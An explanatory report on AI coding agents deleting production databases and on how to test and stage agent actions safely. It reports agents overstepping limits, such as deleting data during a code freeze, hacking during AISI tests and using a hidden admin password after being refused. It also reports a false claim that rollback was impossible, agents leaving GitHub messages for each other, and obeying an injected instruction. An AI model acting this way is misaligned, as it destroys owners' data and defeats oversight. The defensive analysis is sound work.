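In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, but the agent deleted his production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. Replit hadn't automatically separated development databases from production ones, and Fortune (2025) reports that it began doing so afterward.

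The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. This was wrong, as Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY (2025) reproduces. Lemkin might have given up on data he could still get back. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback.

DataTalks.Club's production database was deleted in February 2026 because of a Terraform state file. Alexey Grigorev, who ran the club's course platform, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code and Terraform to move a different website to AWS. To save $5–10 a month, he put it in the same Terraform setup as the course platform, although Claude advised him to keep them separate.

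Grigorev had also just changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began creating it all again. He noticed the long list of new objects, stopped the command and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. Without his noticing, Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one.

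Claude then proposed Terraform's "destroy" command, arguing that Terraform had created the duplicates and should remove them. This argument was reasonable for the newer state file, but the old one listed the course platform. The command deleted the platform's database, network and automated snapshots. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

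Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The shared setup seems at least as important, because Terraform could not have reached the course database through a state file that covered only the new website. Grigorev is the only source for the order of events, though he blames himself and had little reason to invent an embarrassing story.

The evidence for a fourth deletion, in July 2026, is thinner. It comes from a single Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) retells in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"). A developer had given Claude Opus 5 direct access to the working database of a personal website. The agent ran a comparison command from Prisma, a toolkit for managing databases. The command needs a "shadow database", a scratch database that Prisma clears before use, and the agent gave it the address of the working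 database.

Prisma reset all 22 tables. It rebuilt the structure from outdated files, so two newer tables disappeared. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources. Antipov's headline says Claude confused production with a test environment, but the details show only that it put the wrong address in a setting. Claude may not have known that Prisma clears the shadow database, and a command that compares two structures sounds read-only.

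On the day Antipov's article appeared, Prisma announced a new version without a shadow database or a reset command. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, presents this as removing the danger by design. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, but a tool that never clears a database is safer than one that relies on being given the right address.

### AISI's tests with internet access

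In its July 2026 tests, AISI deliberately left the route to real systems open so that the agents could download tools. It had also turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

No agent broke out of its sandbox. The sandbox kept the agents away from AISI's own systems, but it didn't protect anyone on the internet. Some prompts also wrongly led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, which may have encouraged it to look elsewhere. AISI doesn't consider this a full explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs that had the right instructions.

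The runs weren't fully separate either. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. The 10 runs with unsanctioned actions therefore weren't all independent, and dividing 10 by 122 gives a poor estimate of how often a fresh run would go wrong.

The activity began on July 25, but AISI discovered it only on July 28, when general security monitoring flagged traffic through an anonymity network. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour. It found that no real-world harm had resulted, partly because a human maintainer refused the malicious code. It now plans to require a reason for granting internet access and to monitor tests as they run.

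Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organization disclosed similar cases on the same day. The disclosure came soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed its own incidents.

### What a mistake does to a database

People rarely write about mistakes that caused no damage, so these stories can't show how often a mistake leads to permanent loss. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu measured this in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (November 2026). They invented a shop with separate production and staging data and marked every fiftieth production record as protected. They counted a run as a permanent loss if a protected record was still missing or wrongly altered after they had tried the database's own ways of undoing the change.

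The first part of the study involved no AI model. A script applied a library of 22 mistakes to four database systems, or "engines": PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. The mistakes included dropping a table, deleting every row and running a staging clean-up against production. Without any preparation for recovery, most of them caused permanent loss:

| Engine | Mistakes that caused permanent loss without a backup, out of those that applied | The same with the vendor's minimum backup |
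|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | None |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 | None |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | None |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | None |

For the first three engines, the minimum backup was a copy of the data plus a log of later changes, which can restore the database to the moment before the mistake. For SQLite, it was only a copy of the file. The perfect result shows that the vendors' instructions work, but the researchers made the backups just after loading the data, and no customer placed an order between the backup and the mistake. A real shop that restored a copied SQLite file would lose every order placed since the copy.

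Restoring the data didn't undo everything. One mistake created a new administrator account, and on MySQL and MariaDB the account was still there after the restore. An operator should therefore check who has access as well as whether the records are back.

In the second part, six small open-weight models worked as agents on nine engines, in 9,468 trials. They were given routine-sounding tasks, such as clearing junk out of staging or freeing disk space, and the instructions didn't mention any danger. This part had no prepared backups. The main comparison covers four of the models, with 432 trials for each engine and permission setup.

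The researchers compared each engine's default setup with a "least privilege" login, which has only the rights its work requires. On most engines, this login could add, change and delete individual records but not drop or empty whole tables.

| Engine | Any protected record lost: default | Any protected record lost: least privilege | Original record lost: default | Original record lost: least privilege |
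|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | Not applicable | About 6% | Not applicable |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |

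The last two columns exclude the production database's backup copy of its orders table. Of the 392 trials with permanent loss under default settings, 215 lost records only from that copy. Most of these trials came from a task that listed the tables in use and told the agent to remove everything else. The list left out the backup, so the agent was following its instructions literally.

Agents destroyed protected records in 62 of Cassandra's 432 default trials. Its figure is still zero because Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and the researchers could undo every loss. ClickHouse keeps dropped tables for eight minutes. The researchers added the recovery test for these two engines after seeing their first results and ran it seconds after each mistake, much sooner than most people would notice one.

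In Valkey, a default can send a staging command to production. A Valkey server can hold several numbered databases, and every new connection starts in database 0. The researchers had put production in database 0 and staging in database 1, and they told the agent so. In 23 trials, the agent tried to empty staging without switching databases first and emptied production instead. These mistakes would have been harmless if staging had been in database 0. In another 15 trials, the agent used a command that empties every database on the server, so a different layout would not have helped.

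### What restricted permissions did and didn't prevent

On Valkey, least privilege blocked both of those commands, and the loss of original records fell to zero. It made almost no difference to that loss on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, because most of the damage there came from deletions and edits that the restricted login still allowed. Between a third and just over half of that damage happened when an agent followed an instruction hidden in a customer support note to delete cancelled orders.

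Agents sometimes found another way to do what the database had blocked. In the task about freeing disk space, the restricted login couldn't drop or empty a table, but in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL, the agent deleted rows from the same table instead.

Permissions also failed to stop one of the scripted mistakes, a staging clean-up run on production. The login could delete rows in both environments, so the command was valid. A filter for dangerous commands missed it too, because the command looked ordinary. To prevent this mistake, the shop would need a login that works only in staging.

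A restricted login is also little help if the agent can find a stronger one. The researchers hid an administrator's password in an ordinary production table. The password appeared in the agent's results in 106 of the 4,032 trials with least privilege, and the agent used it in 24 of those, usually after the database had refused a change that the task required. This resembles the PocketOS deletion, where the agent also met an obstacle and used a credential meant for something else.

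An agent's report isn't a reliable guide to the damage either. At least one in five of the damaging trials ended without a usable report from the agent, usually because it had used up its turns before it could write one. The shop should compare the data before and after a run instead of asking the agent what it changed.

The percentages probably won't carry over to a commercial agent. The models were small versions that ran on one laptop, and on Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey they completed only 8–26% of ordinary tasks. Stronger models might make fewer careless mistakes or find the hidden password more often. The loss rate varied from 3.0% to 16.8% between models, about as much as it varied between engines. Each engine had only about a dozen kinds of task, so many of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

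Some results depend on how the researchers set up the engines. MySQL normally keeps a log that can help rebuild lost data, but they turned the log off while loading the data and cleared the log before each trial. The team also makes a database tool, LibreDB Studio, and disclosed that one possible result would have favored its approach to read-only access.

The researchers registered seven hypotheses in advance, and three met their criteria. Two of these did so largely because of how the researchers had defined the setups. The third, that attempted damage varies more between engines than between models, held only under the original way of counting. The findings about mechanisms, such as Cassandra's snapshots and Valkey's default database, are more reliable than the rankings because anyone can check them in the software.

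The study covers only commands sent to a database. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the agents deleted the storage or server beneath the database, so a restricted database login would not have saved the data.

### Keeping a mistake inside staging

The shop should start by giving staging its own database server and login, preferably in a separate account at the hosting company, so that no staging token can reach a production disk. Before the first run, someone should search the agent's files and settings for production secrets and remove any they find. Someone should also test what each token can do, since Crane's token could do far more than he intended.

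Network isolation needs a check before every run, because settings change and people misunderstand each other. Anthropic's test machines were online partly because of such a misunderstanding. A short script in the agent's own environment could try to reach the live database, the mail service and an outside website, and cancel the run if any attempt succeeds. It should also confirm that it can reach the staging database, because a broken script that can't connect to anything would otherwise pass the isolation check.

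For tasks that need downloads, the shop can keep approved copies of the software on its own server, which is safer than allowing access to a public site. AISI's agents used GitHub to contact people and leave messages for each other, so permission to visit a site should not automatically include permission to post there.

Delayed deletion helps only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, which would have been too late under ClickHouse's eight-minute default but well within Railway's 48 hours. But 48 hours would be too short if the shop's agent deleted a disk at 6 PM on Friday and nobody noticed until 9 AM on Monday, 63 hours later. A week would be a better choice for a business that closes at weekends. The agent's credentials should not allow it to cancel the delay.

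The shop can do the same for individual accounts by marking them as deleted, hiding them from the website and erasing them a month later.

Backups need to be out of the agent's reach. Kaya and colleagues point out that the data at Replit, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club survived because of a layer the agent couldn't reach. Crane and Grigorev had to wait to learn from their hosting companies whether such a copy existed. The shop could send its backups to a different company, using a key that can add files but not delete or overwrite them. A copy in the production database is much less useful, since an agent told to tidy up may well remove it.

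A backup also has to work. Grigorev now has a program that creates a new database from the latest backup every night and runs a simple query on it. Counting rows would catch an empty or unreadable backup but not one that is missing last week's orders, so the shop should also check the date of the newest order.

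## When a clean test run justifies acting for real

Suppose the shop's agent has finished the clean-up on a branch of the live database. It deleted 1,240 accounts there, ran into no errors and reported success. The manager now has to decide whether that is enough to justify doing the same in production. That depends mostly on how likely the run was to expose a mistake if there was one, because a run that would have looked clean either way is no evidence that the clean-up is safe.

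### What a clean run is worth

The manager can put a rough value on a test run with five quantities:

- *p* is the chance, before the test, that the action is harmful.
- *L* is the loss if the shop carries out a harmful action.
- *s* is the chance that the test run reveals the harm, if there is any.
- *f* is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the run flags a harmless action.
- *D* is the cost of a false alarm, such as staff time and delay.

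If the shop acts without a test, its expected loss is *pL*. If it tests first and cancels whatever the run flags, it suffers the loss only when the action is harmful and the run misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *s*). The test therefore avoids an expected loss of *psL*. In return, the shop pays for the test (*C*) and sometimes for a false alarm, so testing pays when:

*psL* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*fD*

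Bayes' rule gives the chance of harm that remains after a clean run:

P(harmful | clean) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The numerator covers harmful actions that the run missed, and the denominator covers every action that comes out clean.

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 2% chance that the clean-up is badly wrong, and that a bad clean-up would cost $500,000, mostly in lost trade customers. If a faithful copy reveals 90% of harmful actions and gives no false alarms, a clean run lowers the chance of harm from 2% to 0.2%. But if only 60% of the possible causes of harm can appear in the copy, and the run catches 90% of those, *s* is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, and the chance of harm after a clean run is almost five times as high.

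| Test before acting | *s* | Chance of harm after a clean result | Expected loss if the shop then acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2% | $10,000 |
| One run on a faithful copy | 90% | 0.20% | $1,020 |
| One run on a copy that can show 60% of causes | 54% | 0.93% | $4,650 |
| Endless runs on that second copy | 60% | 0.81% | $4,050 |

Repeating the run can't reduce the chance of harm below about 0.81%, because runs can't reveal causes that are missing from the copy. If each run independently catches 90% of what the copy can show, the second run avoids a further $540 of expected loss and the third only $54. The actual savings are probably smaller, since agents tend to repeat some of their mistakes. A different kind of check is worth far more. If an employee compares the list with the shop's invoices and catches half of the harm that the first run missed, the check lowers the remaining chance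 to 0.47% and avoids about $2,300 of expected loss.

These inputs are partly guesses. Reviewers can get a rough value for *p* from shadow runs, for instance by judging that one proposal in fifty would have done harm. Testers can estimate *s* by planting known mistakes and counting how many the run exposes. But they can only plant mistakes that someone has thought of, so the share of causes missing from the copy stays uncertain.

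If the guess for *p* is wrong, the result will be wrong too. With no false alarms, a clean run multiplies the odds of harm by 1 − *s*, so the test with *s* = 54% cuts them roughly in half, whatever they were before. A new agent with a 20% chance of harm would still have about a 10% chance after a clean run.

False alarms cost little in this example. If the run flags 10% of harmless actions and each false alarm costs $2,000, the expected cost is about $200. The bigger danger is that people get used to overriding the warnings, which lowers *s* without anyone noticing.

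The manager should also count the runs that failed. If the agent deleted the wrong accounts three times and passed only after the manager reworded its instructions, those failures are evidence that *p* was higher than 2%. The new wording may also work only on the test records, so a clean run on different data would be more convincing than another on the same data.

Even after a good test, the risk can be too large for a small benefit. If a tidier database is worth $1,000 to the shop, it doesn't justify an expected loss of $4,650. But if the shop hides the accounts for a month before erasing them, a mistake might cost $10,000 instead of $500,000. The expected loss after the same imperfect run is then $93, far lower than any number of repeat runs on that copy could make it.

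### What hundreds of clean runs establish

The clean-up is a single job, but if the shop also wants an agent to handle account requests all day, it needs to know how often the agent fails.

If an agent fails a fraction *q* of tasks and the test runs are independent, the chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *q* = 1% and *n* = 300, that is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. An agent that fails at least 1% of the time would therefore pass all 300 runs less than 5% of the time, so 300 clean runs put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. More generally, after *n* clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

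The true rate may be well below the limit, but the runs don't show that it is. At 10,000 actions a day, a 1% failure rate means 100 failures a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is no more than one failure a day would take about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, establishing the 1% limit takes 473 runs instead of about 300.

The rule assumes independent runs, but test runs often share data, instructions and blind spots. Three hundred runs on a copy that contains no phone customers provide no evidence about how the agent handles phone customers. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied the safety system of a nuclear power plant and found that assuming independence can make a reliability estimate extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptably high failure rate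 may still be very likely to pass a long test.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that a few failures sometimes support more confidence than none. One way to understand this is that a broken test would also produce a perfect record. A few failures at least show that the test can detect something.

### The limits of reliability testing

The gap between what tests can show and what users need is far wider for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, started from a common requirement for airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. They asked what someone with no earlier evidence about a program could conclude from *t*<sub>0</sub> hours of testing without a failure. If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, the chance of getting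 through another *t* hours is:

P(no failure for another *t* hours) = *t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000, but only a 9% chance of running another 10,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, testers would first have to observe a billion, which would take about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, an agent that has completed 300 tasks without failure has roughly even odds of doing the same for the next 300, which would take 43 minutes at 10,000 tasks a day.

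Fixing faults doesn't close the gap, because testers tend to find the frequent ones first. In test data from a command and control system, by the 40th failure the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the shop shouldn't assume its old test results still apply after it rewrites the agent's instructions or switches models.

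In another 1993 paper, which *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software. They argued that treating a program as a black box and testing only its inputs and outputs requires more testing than anyone can do, and that modeling its internal structure does too.

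Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as that the same team has built reliable software before or that an earlier version worked for years. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that such evidence adds less than people expect. Someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins. A track record also helps only modestly. After *n* successes in *n* independent attempts, and with no other evidence, the expected chance of success on the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so twenty successful clean-ups would give 21/22, or about 95%. Even this assumes that the next job is like the others, which is doubtful if the model behind the agent has changed.

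Independent versions of a program can check each other, but the gain is limited. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too, even if separate teams wrote them. The same is probably true of one language model reviewing another's work.

System design offers the more useful reply for agents. *Design for Validation*, a paper on flight-critical computers, proposes building a system so that its reliability doesn't directly depend on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. An agent's rate of rare, disastrous mistakes is one such quantity. If the shop hides accounts before erasing them and keeps backups that the agent can't reach, a bad deletion is only an inconvenience. The shop's safety then depends on whether the restore works, which someone can test in an afternoon.

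Ordinary testing is still useful. Littlewood and Strigini say it can give accurate predictions for modest reliability goals if the test cases are statistically representative of real use. A shop that can tolerate one recoverable mistake in a hundred requests has a goal in that range. A payment company whose agent performs ten million irreversible actions a day and can accept one disaster a month is outside it, because it would need about 900 million clean runs.

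### Combining simulated trials with a few real ones

Real trials are expensive and simulated ones are biased, but a statistical method called prediction-powered inference can use both. Testers run a small random sample of cases in reality and in the simulator, measure how far the simulator is off on average, and correct the results of a much larger set of simulations:

estimated real success = average simulated success + average (real − simulated) on the paired cases

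Suppose the agent handles 60 randomly chosen live requests with an employee watching, and the shop then simulates the same 60. The agent succeeds in 42 of the real ones (70%) and 51 of the simulated ones (85%), so the simulator overstates the success rate by 15 percentage points. If the agent then succeeds in 88% of another 1,000 simulated requests, subtracting those 15 points gives a corrected estimate of 73%.

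The gain in precision depends on how often the simulator matches the real result in individual cases. If real and simulated results disagree in 11 of the 60 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points, compared with about 12 from the real trials alone. Matching that margin without the simulator would take 75 real trials, so the simulations save 15. If the results disagree in 19 pairs with the same totals, the margin grows to about 14 points, and the shop would do better to use the real trials alone.

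Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used this method on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. For each estimate, they paired 60 real results with simulated ones and added hundreds or thousands of further simulations. They tested two control programs, one of them in an easier and a harder setting:

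| Robot control program | Correlation between real and simulated results | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General-purpose, including a difficult starting position | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General-purpose, easier positions only | −0.05 | None |

In the last case, the robot did well with most objects, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences that remained, so more simulations didn't help. Even in the successful cases, the benefit of extra simulations leveled off, because the 60 real trials limited how well the researchers could measure the simulator's bias.

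A saving of a fifth to a quarter is useful but modest, especially since someone has to build the simulator. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the method to finer robot movements, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that uses a smaller number of human ratings to correct cheap ones by language models. Nobody seems to have published a comparable saving for agents that act on real business systems.

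The shop would have to choose its real trials at random. Employees will be tempted to pick requests that look safe, and the correction would then apply only to safe-looking requests. Most versions of the method also assume that earlier results don't influence which cases the testers try next.

Prediction-powered inference is also a poor tool for rare disasters. If no disaster occurs in either the real trials or the simulations, the correction and the estimated disaster rate are both zero. But by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 5% after 60 real trials without a disaster, and simulations that can't produce the disaster don't lower that limit.

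### Starting small in production

Limited release lets the shop learn from production while it has little to lose there. On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends deploying agents in phases, with gradually increasing access and autonomy, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or pull back. It also says that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

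In its January 2026 framework, Singapore's government agency IMDA similarly suggests controlling a rollout by who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. The agency advises testing in an environment that mirrors production, but warns against giving an agent access too early to tools that affect the real world. It also says that some risk will always remain and that each organization has to judge whether that risk is tolerable.

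This is expert advice rather than experimental evidence, and the recommendations on gradual rollout don't say how many clean cases justify the next step. The shop can work that out for the clean-up. Once the agent has produced its list of 1,240 accounts, the program can choose accounts from it at random and delete them in growing batches, with someone checking each one:

| Accounts deleted so far, all correct | 95% upper limit on the share that are wrong | Possible wrong deletions among the rest |
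|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 170 |
| 120 | 2.5% | 28 |
| 420 | 0.7% | 6 |

Because the list is fixed and the choice is random, these limits hold even if all the errors have the same cause, such as missing phone orders. They don't cover problems that depend on volume.

The first batch also limits the loss. If the $500,000 were spread evenly over the accounts, a batch of 20 would put about $8,000 at risk. It probably isn't, because a few trade customers may account for most of it. The manager could leave those customers out of the early batches, but then a clean result wouldn't show whether the agent handles their accounts correctly, and someone would have to check them by hand. IMDA's suggestion to start with trained or experienced users involves the same trade-off. These users are more likely to notice a mistake, but they write clearer requests than the people who come later.

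The cap on each batch should be in the program that carries out the deletions, where the agent can't change it.

Every limit in the table assumes that the shop would notice a wrong deletion. A customer who last ordered by phone 18 months ago may not discover for months that their account is gone. If only 30% of wrongly deleted customers complain before the next batch, the true error rate after 20 deletions without a complaint could be as high as about 46%, rather than 14%. The shop should therefore check each deleted account against its invoices instead of waiting for complaints.

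The affected person may not be the one the agent was dealing with. ASD (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. A survey of satisfied users would miss this kind of harm. The joint guidance recommends several independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with system logs. The shop could start by counting every record that changed, whoever it belongs to.

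Before the first batch, the manager should decide what results would stop the release, because it is easy to explain away a bad result afterward. For the clean-up, the rule could be to stop at the first account with a recent order, or at any change outside the approved list. A program should enforce the rule where possible. IMDA suggests that minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones should halt the agent until a person has reviewed them. Someone should also test the stop switch, including from a phone, before the release begins.

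The manager can stop early for safety without statistical justification, but needs it to expand early. If the manager checks the figures every evening and expands on the first day they look good enough, the 95% no longer applies, because a mediocre agent gets many chances to have one lucky day. Badithela and colleagues mention sequential methods that remain valid whenever the tester stops, but fixing the batch sizes in advance is simpler and good enough for the shop.

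### Applying the conditions to the shop

A clean run on the branch is a good reason to delete the real accounts if five conditions hold. The manager's first plan, to give the agent the production password and ask it to repeat the task, fails most of them.

| Condition | Problem with the first plan | What the shop can do |
|---|---|---|
| The real action is the same as the tested one | The agent writes a new deletion command | Have the program delete the saved list of account numbers |
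| The relevant data hasn't changed | Customers have logged in since the branch began | Recheck each account in the same transaction as the deletion |
| The copy contains the relevant causes of harm | The branch has the linked orders but not the mail service | Handle the emails separately |
| Someone checks the result independently | Only the agent says that the accounts are inactive | Compare a random sample with the invoices |
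| The shop can recover from a mistake or cap its cost | The deletion is permanent | Hide the accounts for a month and keep a separate backup |

Using the saved list also means the agent no longer makes the deletion, so it can't behave differently if it realizes that production is real.

The phone orders show why a faithful copy isn't enough. If employees never enter phone orders in the last-order column, the branch has the same gap. The agent deletes the phone customers' accounts, the database accepts the command and the run looks clean, because nothing in the copy reveals the missing orders. Another run, or a review by a second model that reads the same column, would probably miss the mistake too, but an employee with the invoices would catch it.

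A sample of 50 accounts is a reasonable start. If 10% of the list are active phone customers, the sample has a 99.5% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are, the chance is about 40%, so a clean sample could still leave a dozen customers on the list. If the employee finds one, the manager should work out why it was there, correct the rule and test again with a new sample, rather than just remove that account.

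After these changes, the shop can reasonably delete the accounts in batches. A dozen wrongly hidden accounts would be embarrassing, but the shop could restore them within the month. If it couldn't hide the accounts first, a clean run and a clean sample would be much weaker grounds for deleting them, and someone should probably check every account on the list.

The shop has to decide differently about the emails, because it can't test them on the branch or take them back. It can still limit the harm by changing the message. An email that says "we plan to close your account in 30 days; reply if you want to keep it" does little damage if it reaches the wrong person, and the replies may reveal errors in the list before any deletion. After a first batch of 20, the shop could send no more than 200 a day. This wouldn't show what happens when it sends a thousand at once, but it would no longer need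 to send that many together. The mailing would take about a week instead of an afternoon.
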